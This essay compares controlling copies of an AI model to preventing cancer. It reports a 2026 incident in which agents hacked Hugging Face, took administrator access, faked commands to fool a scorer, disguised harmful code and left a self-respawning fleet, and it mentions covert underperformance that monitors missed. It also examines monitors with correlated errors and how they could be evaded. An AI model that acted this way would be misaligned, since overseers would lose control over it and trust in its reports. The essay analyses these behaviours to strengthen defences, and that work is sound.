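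In another simulation, developers release new AIs over five years. The preparation each new AI needs falls from 10 years to one, and its estimate of that time becomes more accurate. Across 10,000 runs, the first attack typically comes after 1.7 years, from an AI that underestimates the preparation it needs by 7.6 years. titotal calls these models illustrations and says nobody should treat them as serious predictions.

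These simulations assume that the guesses are independent, which is reasonable for AIs from many developers but not for copies of the same model. If the 1,000 guesses instead have a correlation of 0.99, the lowest will be only about eight months below the average. The chance of an attack more than four years too early then falls from near certainty to about 5 per cent. The copies could still all be overconfident, but they would then attack at about the same time, so the first attack would give little warning of the others.

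titotal considers the possibility that AIs might cooperate and replies that thousands of "wildly different" AIs would struggle to trust one another. For copies of one model, that reply loses much of its force. titotal's point about risk holds up better. An AI with little time left, or one that accepts very long odds, may attack even if it knows it will probably lose.

### The agents that did not wait

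The agents in the 2026 incidents did little to hide from people. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes a forensic analysis by Hugging Face that counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. Agents running on a different OpenAI model later found the old messages and built on them. By 19 July they had full administrator access to one of the company's research clusters, according to Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*. Cotra told Patel that the agents were then "really loud", which alerted OpenAI's security staff, who quickly shut them down.

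These agents had little to gain by waiting, because each aimed to pass an exercise within a limited budget of computing time. In the inequality, *k* was close to zero, because a chance that came after the exercise ended would be worthless to them. Their haste is therefore weak evidence about how a model with a long-term aim would behave, but it does support the commenter who expected smaller misconduct to come before any attempt at a takeover.

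The agents were capable of concealment. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7 per cent of the records they examined contained faked commands, where an agent appeared to run one command but actually ran another. More than a dozen agents had helped to develop the technique. The agents meant to fool the scorer, but a human investigator would have read the same records. In another case, an agent submitting harmful code to Hugging Face described it in innocuous terms because a person might review it.

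Cotra thinks the agents ignored people largely because of what they had read. If the research paper on which they based their beliefs about the scorer had said that humans check the results, she expects the agents would have put the same effort into deceiving humans, perhaps by watching staff messages for signs of suspicion. Nobody has tested this, but the agents would already have the abilities to do it in a different context.

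The contact between agents began much as a tumour does, with an early, isolated case. On 12 May, almost two months before the attack on Hugging Face, an agent couldn't finish a task because the researchers had forgotten to supply a file. It left a note in a shared software store asking whether anyone had found the file, though it thought a reply unlikely. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The AI industry has a really dark* traces how other agents answered and started their own threads over the following days.

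The attack happened even though OpenAI had spotted warning signs months earlier, as Olson (2026) notes in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*. Digital Spirits' *What Makes a Warning Shot?* points to signs outside the company too, including evidence from April that models could hack and break out of confinement, and JadePuffer, an automated ransomware operation that came to light on 1 July and that even most people in AI policy missed. In cancer screening, too, finding a tumour early helps only if someone acts on the result.

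### The clearest warning, or only the first

Cotra regards the Hugging Face attack as a major warning. According to Platformer, she wrote in late August that it felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover that begins inside an AI company. "More than halfway" is her impression rather than a measurement. She expected that within about six months, or by early 2027, the most advanced agents would be able to set up a group of copies that the company didn't know it was running. Such a group could recruit newer models and interfere with the company's monitoring.

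She also told Patel that this might be the clearest warning anyone ever gets. The agents were capable enough to do something alarming and careless enough for people to notice. Later agents may pay more attention to people, for example if developers start including human judgements in their training. They may succeed in altering logs, which these agents mostly failed to do. They may also stop reasoning in English, and investigators would then have to ask another AI what had happened. If they stayed inside the company that runs them, no outside victim could raise the alarm.

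Chance played a large part in exposing the July attack. The Decoder reports that OpenAI took at least a week after the first problematic behaviour to realise that its own models were responsible, and by then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. *Thoughts on the recent OpenAI hack*, a LessWrong post, suggests that OpenAI disclosed what had happened partly because Hugging Face had already gone public. In November, OpenAI reported covert underperformance, most of which its monitors had missed. This also supports Cotra's expectation that some misconduct will be harder to see.

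Several people at other companies and in AI safety reacted much as she did. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, worried that AI systems coordinate better than humans and act much faster. His colleague Ethan Perez wrote that no lab has a robust solution. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Alone again facing the possibility of AI takeover as the*, called the attack as clear a warning as people could reasonably have hoped for at this stage.

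Others blame the incident more on poor engineering than on the agents. Haldar, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, calls it a systems problem more than an alignment problem and would rather read about it in the dry style of a crash report. Ann Dooms, a professor at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, argues on the university's website that the agents had developed no malicious intentions and were simply operating under inadequate scoring and monitoring. Olson also sees the danger in weak safeguards and objects to words such as "wanting", which can suggest that the software is sentient.

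The engineering failures were real, and better isolation would probably have prevented this attack. But Cotra's forecast doesn't depend on malice or sentience. An agent whose only goal is to pass a test has a reason to hide from human reviewers if it believes they can fail it. Patel similarly said that people could call the whole thing matrix multiplication and should still worry about losing control of it. The critics' case is stronger on the remedy, because developers can fix a poorly isolated test environment now but don't yet know how to remove the inclination to cheat.

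Hugging Face had reported that the agents built a "self-respawning fleet" across 11 of its machines. Patel went further than Cotra and wondered whether the agents could already have kept a hidden group running somewhere. Cotra couldn't rule this out, and said it depends heavily on each company's security.

### What an early case can teach

Developers can learn more from an early defection by an AI copy than doctors can from an early tumour, because the other copies have the same weights. If an impossible task leads one copy to break out of its test environment, developers should expect the same task to lead others to do so. Cotra notes that OpenAI also reported a breakout on an impossible biology task, which suggests that impossibility mattered more than the subject of hacking. Cotra's team found no particular evidence that the subject explained the behaviour but couldn't test this, because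 OpenAI had withdrawn the main model involved and let nobody run it. If the model had been kept available under tight security, researchers could have tested the explanation with replays.

Without such tests, a warning may do little good. *Will there be warning shots?*, on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares AI with spaceflight. When a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1, NASA's engineers understood their spacecraft well enough to find the cause, and six of the seven crews NASA later sent to land on the Moon succeeded. Researchers can seldom explain an AI model's behaviour in such detail.

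An early case is also weak evidence about how copies will behave in contexts that none has met yet, and it may mislead people about how capable later defectors will be. titotal argues that the first attacker will be the worst at judging its chances and probably bad at attacking too. titotal admits that people might laugh at the attempt and relax, but expects a series of stronger attempts to change their minds. Copies of one model might not produce that series, because they are all about equally capable.

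The defections that people detect are also a biased sample. Suppose, using invented figures, that 50 careless copies and 50 careful ones defect, and that monitors catch 90 per cent of the careless ones and 2 per cent of the careful ones. Of the 46 copies caught, 45 are careless, so defectors will look careless even though half of them are careful. If the developer then fixes whatever made the careless copies defect, the number caught falls by 98 per cent, from 46 to one, but the number of defections only halves.

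Training can make this bias worse. Cotra warns that if a developer deletes the training runs in which a monitor caught cheating and keeps the rest, training still rewards the cheating the monitor missed. The next model may learn to cheat in ways the monitor misses. She would prefer developers to find and fix the tasks that reward cheating, then restart training from a point before the model met them.

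## Which lessons from preventing and treating cancer still apply?

Doctors have been trying to prevent, find and remove defecting cells for far longer than developers have been trying to control AI copies. Five of their lessons seem easy to apply to AI copies, but each depends on a particular feature of cancer, and AI copies have some of these features only partly or not at all.

### Several barriers are better than one

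A cell has to escape several controls before it becomes cancerous, and some of the earliest evidence for this came from death rates. In *The age distribution of cancer and a multi-stage theory of carcinogenesis*, Armitage and Doll (1954) compared deaths from 17 types of cancer in England and Wales across age groups. For cancers of the digestive organs, the death rate rose roughly with the fifth or sixth power of age. A simple model in which a cell becomes cancerous only after several successive changes explains this rise.

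Suppose a cell needs *k* changes in a fixed order, and each has a small, constant chance of happening in any year, *u*₁ for the first, *u*₂ for the second and so on. By age *t*, the chance that the first *k* − 1 changes have all happened is about *u*₁*t* × *u*₂*t* × … × *u*ₖ₋₁*t*, divided by (*k* − 1)! because only one of the possible orders counts. The last change then follows at the rate *u*ₖ. Since *t* appears *k* − 1 times, the rate of new cancers is proportional to

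*t*ᵏ⁻¹.

Doubling a person's age multiplies the rate by 2⁵, or 32, with six steps and by 2⁶, or 64, with seven. An extra barrier also cuts the rate sharply. If a seventh change is required and has a yearly chance of one in 10,000 (an invented figure), the rate at age 50 is less than a thousandth of what it would be with six steps.

The death rates don't establish the exact number of steps. Armitage and Doll pointed out that fewer steps would be enough if one of the changes became more likely with age, and that other diseases, such as stomach ulcers, become more common with age in a similar way. Yasui and Liu (2025), in *Single rate-limiting event of carcinogenesis*, found that 7, 10 and 13 steps all fitted the figures for pancreatic cancer about equally well. They argue that the last step is the bottleneck, because the early changes are common in healthy tissue and cancer is rare. After someone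 has had cancer in one kidney, the yearly risk in the other stays constant for decades, as expected if only one step remains.

The barriers to cancer matter a great deal, however many there are. People born with one defective copy of *TP53* have about a 90 per cent lifetime risk of cancer, according to *Peto's Paradox*.

Barriers protect this well only if they fail independently. Suppose an operator has three safeguards that each miss 1 per cent of dangerous actions. If their failures are independent, all three will miss about one dangerous action in a million (0.01³). But if one dangerous action in a thousand exploits a flaw that all three share, about 1,001 in a million will get through, 1,000 of them because of that flaw. A fourth safeguard with the same flaw would still miss those 1,000.

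Safeguards are especially likely to share a flaw when they run on the same model as the agent they check. An operator might have one copy do a job, a second watch its actions and a third review the result. If a misleading web page causes the first copy to classify a harmful action as harmless, the other two may well make the same mistake. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) reports that models also tend to judge an action more leniently when they took it themselves.

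A monitor that runs on a different model helps less than one might hope. If one model wrongly accepts a share *p*₁ of false claims and another a share *p*₂, the share that both accept is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *r*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)),

where *r* is the correlation between their errors. With error rates of 10 and 5 per cent, this comes to 0.5 per cent when *r* is 0 and about 2.5 per cent when *r* is 0.3. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested pairs drawn from 15 openly available models, using probes to read each model's verdict from its activations. In pairs from the same family, the correlation averaged 0.36 and both models accepted 9.8 per cent of the false claims. In pairs from different families, the correlation fell to 0.26, but the models still both accepted 8.9 per cent. With a second type of probe, the mixed pairs did slightly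 worse than the others.

Larger panels have the same weakness. A panel of *n* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *r* provides about as much evidence as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured a correlation of 0.21 among ten AI judges, so the ten provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were each right more than 90 per cent of the time, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Adding five weaker models to a panel of six leading ones increased its evidence from the equivalent of 1.9 independent judges to 3.8.

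Researchers disagree about how much using models from different developers reduces shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models from the same developer make errors that are more alike, while Hossain and colleagues found little difference among the leading models. Both studies found that more accurate models tend to share more of their errors, so the benefit of mixing developers may shrink as models improve.

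A safeguard that doesn't run on a language model is more likely to fail for a different reason. For example, a persuasive web page has no effect on software that blocks an agent's internet access. Such software can fail in other ways, as when a configuration error left Anthropic's security exercises connected to the internet, but a monitor running on a model needn't have the same weaknesses.

The methods that developers use to make models safe can also fail for the same reasons. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) examined seven methods and seven conditions that might make them fail. Three of the cheapest methods, which train a model on human feedback, on feedback from another AI, or under the supervision of a weaker model, are vulnerable to the same five conditions. One of these is that a model learns early in training to fake good behaviour. Two other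 methods, having models debate each other and adjusting a model's activations, clearly share only one vulnerability, so they would make a better pair. Dung and Mai ran no experiments and call their analysis exploratory.

Cancer risk rises steeply with age, but this pattern doesn't apply to copies of a model with frozen weights. A cell that has lost one barrier to cancer passes the loss to its descendants, which then need one fewer change to become cancerous. A copy that gets past one safeguard has no descendants, and the next session faces every safeguard again. Doubling a model's time in service therefore gives it about twice as many chances to fail, whereas doubling a person's age would make a cancer that requires six changes 32 times as likely. Shared notes can weaken this protection because they let a later copy start where an earlier one stopped, as agents at OpenAI did when they found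 old messages.

### Large bodies need better defences

If every cell carried the same risk, large, long-lived animals would get far more cancer than small, short-lived ones. Humans have about 1,000 times as many cells as mice and live about 30 times as long, but they don't get vastly more cancer, as Compton, Vincze and colleagues (2025) note in *Paradoxical indeed*. Biologists call this Peto's paradox, after the epidemiologist Richard Peto.

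Lynch (2025), in *Peto's paradox revisited (revisited, revisited, revisited, and revisited yet again)*, gives a simplified formula in which the expected cancer risk is proportional to body size times the sixth power of lifespan. If a human is 1,000 times the size of a mouse and lives 30 times as long, a human's risk should be 1,000 × 30⁶, or about 700 billion, times a mouse's.

Biologists have recently argued over whether Peto's paradox exists. Butler, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for Peto's paradox in terrestrial vertebrates*, found that larger species get more cancer than smaller ones. Simons (2025), in *Peto's paradox's relevance is off the scale*, replies that the increase is far smaller than predicted. In Butler and colleagues' data, cancer rose from about 2.5 to 7 per cent while body mass rose roughly 3,000-fold. The two sides disagree mainly about what counts as a paradox,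 since Butler and colleagues also conclude that birds and mammals evolved better control of cell growth as their size changed.

Elephants are the best-known example. *Potential Mechanisms for Cancer Resistance in Elephants* (2015) reports that African elephants have at least 20 copies of *TP53*, compared with one in humans (or 40 and two, counting the versions inherited from each parent separately). About 15 per cent of elephant blood cells destroyed themselves after a dose of radiation, compared with 7 per cent of human cells and 3 per cent of cells from people born with a defective *TP53*. Cancer kills an estimated 5 per cent of elephants and 11 to 25 per cent of humans. But Compton and colleagues cite surveys that found growths of some kind in about 41 per cent of Asian elephants, though far fewer were malignant.

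*TP53 copy number expansion* reports that the extra copies appeared as the elephants' ancestors grew larger. In Scientific American's *How Evolution Helps Us Understand Cancer and Control It*, Aktipis describes a similar pattern in whales and dolphins, where larger species tend to have more cancer-suppressing genes.

Long-lived animals also accumulate mutations more slowly. For *Somatic mutation rates scale with lifespan across mammals* (2022), Cagan, Baez-Ortega and colleagues sequenced small pockets of gut lining from 16 species. Human cells gained about 47 single-letter mutations a year and mouse cells about 796. The species' lifespans differed 30-fold, but the number of mutations per cell at the end of life differed only threefold.

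Body size made little difference to the mutation rate once lifespan was taken into account. A giraffe weighs about 23,000 times as much as a naked mole-rat, but the two live about equally long and their cells mutate at nearly the same rate. Large animals must therefore have relied mostly on other defences, such as the way elephants' bodies readily destroy damaged cells.

These defences evolved over many generations, because animals whose defences were too weak for their size tended to die of cancer before they had many offspring. AI deployments have not gone through this kind of selection. A developer can go from a million sessions a month to a billion within a few years, without any history of billion-session deployments in which only the well-defended ones survived.

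Taller people get more cancer than shorter people, as Lynch notes, presumably because, unlike elephants, they don't have extra copies of *TP53* to offset their size. A deployment that grows a thousandfold with the same safeguards will likewise have about a thousand times as many failures on average. New users also bring new kinds of tasks, so tests that covered most situations in the small deployment may miss many in the large one.

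Developers can at least design a defence without waiting for many deployments to fail. The elephant's method of readily destroying damaged cells would also have fewer drawbacks if applied to AI sessions. A body has to replace the cells it destroys, and each replacement is another chance for a copying error. An operator who ends a session at the first sign of trouble loses some work and computing time, but the new session starts from the same weights.

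### Treatment breeds resistance

Chemotherapy can make a tumour harder to treat, because killing the drug-sensitive cells removes the competitors that had been limiting the growth of resistant cells. *Adaptive therapy and its challenges* calls this competitive release.

Suppose a tumour has a billion cells, of which 1,000 are resistant, and each round of treatment kills 99.9 per cent of the sensitive cells and none of the resistant ones. After the first round, about a million sensitive cells and 1,000 resistant ones remain. After the second, about 1,000 of each remain. The resistant share has risen from one in a million to one in two without any new mutation, and if the tumour grows back under the same drug, nearly all of it will be resistant.

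Some oncologists therefore use adaptive therapy, giving just enough of the drug to keep the tumour small, so that sensitive cells survive and compete with the resistant ones. Aktipis compares the usual approach to spraying crops constantly, which produces pesticide-resistant insects. In early trials with aggressive prostate cancer, she writes, adaptive therapy controlled tumours for at least 34 months, compared with an average of about 13 months for standard treatment. *Artificial Intelligence in Tumor Evolution* reports a smaller benefit from a pilot trial in prostate cancer, a delay of more than 10 months with 53 per cent less of the drug.

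Cancers become resistant to treatment because the surviving cells differ from the dead ones, pass on the difference and multiply. None of this happens when an operator stops a copy of an AI model. Its replacement comes from the same master copy of the weights, and the remaining copies do not multiply, so the next session is exactly as likely to misbehave in a given context as before. An oncologist might hold back treatment to avoid favoring resistant cells, but an operator has no such reason to wait and can end every suspect session at once.

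Files of notes can behave more like a tumour. If an operator deletes every instruction file that contains the word "bypass", files that describe the same forbidden shortcut in other words will survive. If people keep copying those files, the filter will have selected for wording it can't detect. Retraining a model against a detector may also produce resistance, because it can reward misbehaviour that the detector misses. Dung and Mai worry that combining training with methods that act on a model's internals could teach it to deceive more effectively.

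### Catching it early helps

Doctors screen for cancer because small tumours are usually easier to treat. But screening also finds tumours that would never have caused trouble. *Epidemiological evidences on overdiagnosis of prostate and kidney cancers in Korean* states that screening reduces deaths from cancer, but describes overdiagnosis as inevitable and harmful because it leads to unnecessary treatment.

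Doctors have many opportunities to overdiagnose cancer. Ducasse, Arnal and colleagues (2015), in *Cancer*, note that most people have precancerous growths or small, contained tumours in organs such as the prostate, lung and thyroid, which need not become malignant. Yasui and Liu cite a study that found an average of 13 cancer precursors per cubic centimetre of pancreas. This suggests that a whole adult pancreas contains hundreds, though pancreatic cancer is far rarer than these precursors.

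Doctors in South Korea began looking for such growths on a large scale after the government launched a national cancer screening programme in 1999. The programme didn't cover the thyroid, but cheap ultrasound scans of the neck became common. *Income differences in screening, incidence, postoperative complications, and mortality of thyroid cancer* reports that diagnoses of thyroid cancer rose from 46.6 to 115.0 per 100,000 people a year between 2006 and 2012. After public concern about overdiagnosis, the figure fell to 63.5 by 2015. Deaths from the disease hardly changed throughout. People with high incomes had more screening, more diagnoses and more complications after surgery, while death rates were higher among people with low incomes.

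The decline in screening may also have caused harm. *Thyroid cancer-specific mortality during 2005–2018 in Korea, aftermath of the overdiagnosis issue* reports that mortality from thyroid cancer was lowest in 2013 and then rose until 2018, and calls for research into whether doctors had overlooked dangerous cases. According to *Beyond Overdiagnosis*, no randomised trial has confirmed that thyroid screening works. The Korean figures are therefore better evidence that screening found many harmless cancers than that it saved no lives.

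Early detection helps most when a fault grows and becomes harder to remove over time. A flaw in frozen weights does neither, but its failures add up for as long as the model is in use. If the flaw causes one failure in three million sessions and the model runs a million sessions a day, finding it 30 days sooner prevents about ten failures. Finding it before release prevents all of them and keeps the flaw out of later models trained on this model's outputs.

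Overdiagnosis is also a problem with AI copies, because a careful search will find many harmless oddities, such as frequent references to goblins. Developers can tell which oddities matter more easily than doctors can with tumors, because they can run the same weights thousands of times in a sealed test environment, but they may still miss the context that makes a habit dangerous.

Treatment can also do harm. Further training to remove a harmless quirk might disturb behaviour that was working well, much as surgery on a harmless thyroid tumour can cause complications. Frequent false alarms might also lead an operator to ignore alerts or lower the monitor's sensitivity, which would let real cases through.

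### Removal is hard once cells have spread

A surgeon can often cut out a single tumour. Once its cells have travelled to other organs, nobody knows where all of them are, and a drug has to reach every one. If a million scattered cells remain and a drug has a 99.999 per cent chance of killing each one, ten will survive on average, and any of them might start a new tumour.

A company that runs all the copies of a model on its own machines can remove them much more easily. It stops new sessions from starting, ends those in progress and clears the weights from the machines' memory. A machine it overlooks may keep running the old weights, but won't spread them to other machines.

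After a company withdraws a model, notes and files left by its copies may remain, and a replacement may pick up the same fault in training, as GPT-5.5 did with the goblin habit. The company must also know about every copy, and it wouldn't if agents had secretly started some.

When weights are publicly released or stolen, copies run on machines that the developer doesn't control. Ordinary cancer is a poor guide to this situation because it normally dies with its host and rarely spreads to others, even through close contact. *The devil is in the details* (Storfer, Hohenlohe and colleagues, 2018) lists only rare exceptions among humans, in which cancer passed to a transplant patient with a weakened immune system or from a mother to her fetus.

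The contagious cancers of dogs and Tasmanian devils are a closer parallel. The dog tumour spreads when living cancer cells pass from one animal to another during mating. According to *A Sixth Modality of Infectious Disease*, it has reached at least 90 countries, and genetic markers show that the tumours all belong to one lineage. Treating one dog doesn't affect the tumours in other dogs, and neither did the death of the dog in which the cancer began.

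Tasmanian devils have two such cancers, both of which cause tumours of the face and mouth. The first began in the cells of a single female and spreads when devils bite each other. It has greatly reduced their numbers, as *The Origins and Vulnerabilities of Two Transmissible Cancers in Tasmanian Devils* describes. *The evolution of two transmissible cancers in Tasmanian devils* dates the first cancer to about 1986, based on the mutations in 78 tumours. Nobody noticed it until 1996, by which time removing the original animal would have been useless. The second cancer arose in about 2011, and researchers discovered it three years later.

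Shutting down a developer's own service likewise doesn't affect copies of the model that other people have already downloaded. The developer can publish a corrected version, but each user decides whether to install it. A thief has reason to hide a stolen copy, so it could run for years without the developer knowing, just as the first transmissible cancer found in Tasmanian devils spread for about a decade before anyone noticed it.

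Tasmanian devils pass on their tumours by biting, without meaning to, whereas a person normally has to decide to copy a file of weights. The devil cancers have also continued to mutate, while a downloaded file keeps the original's flaws unless someone retrains the model. A developer has its best chance to prevent harm before the weights are released or stolen, because it can't recall them afterwards.

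The table sets out what each lesson requires and how far it applies to AI copies.

| Lesson from cancer | Feature it requires | Verdict for AI copies |
|---|---|---|
| Several barriers are better than one | Barriers that fail separately | Holds for safeguards with different weaknesses, but offers little protection when they share a flaw |
| Large bodies need better defences | For the defences to exist already, many generations of selection | The need remains, but developers have to build the defences themselves |
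| Treatment breeds resistance | Survivors that differ, pass on the difference and multiply | Falls for stopping copies; may hold for filtering notes and for retraining against a detector |
| Catching it early helps | A fault that grows and becomes harder to treat | Holds in altered form: the flaw stays the same, but finding it sooner prevents failures |
| Removal is hard once cells have spread | Cells or copies that nobody can fully locate or control | Falls for copies on the developer's own machines; holds for public or stolen weights |
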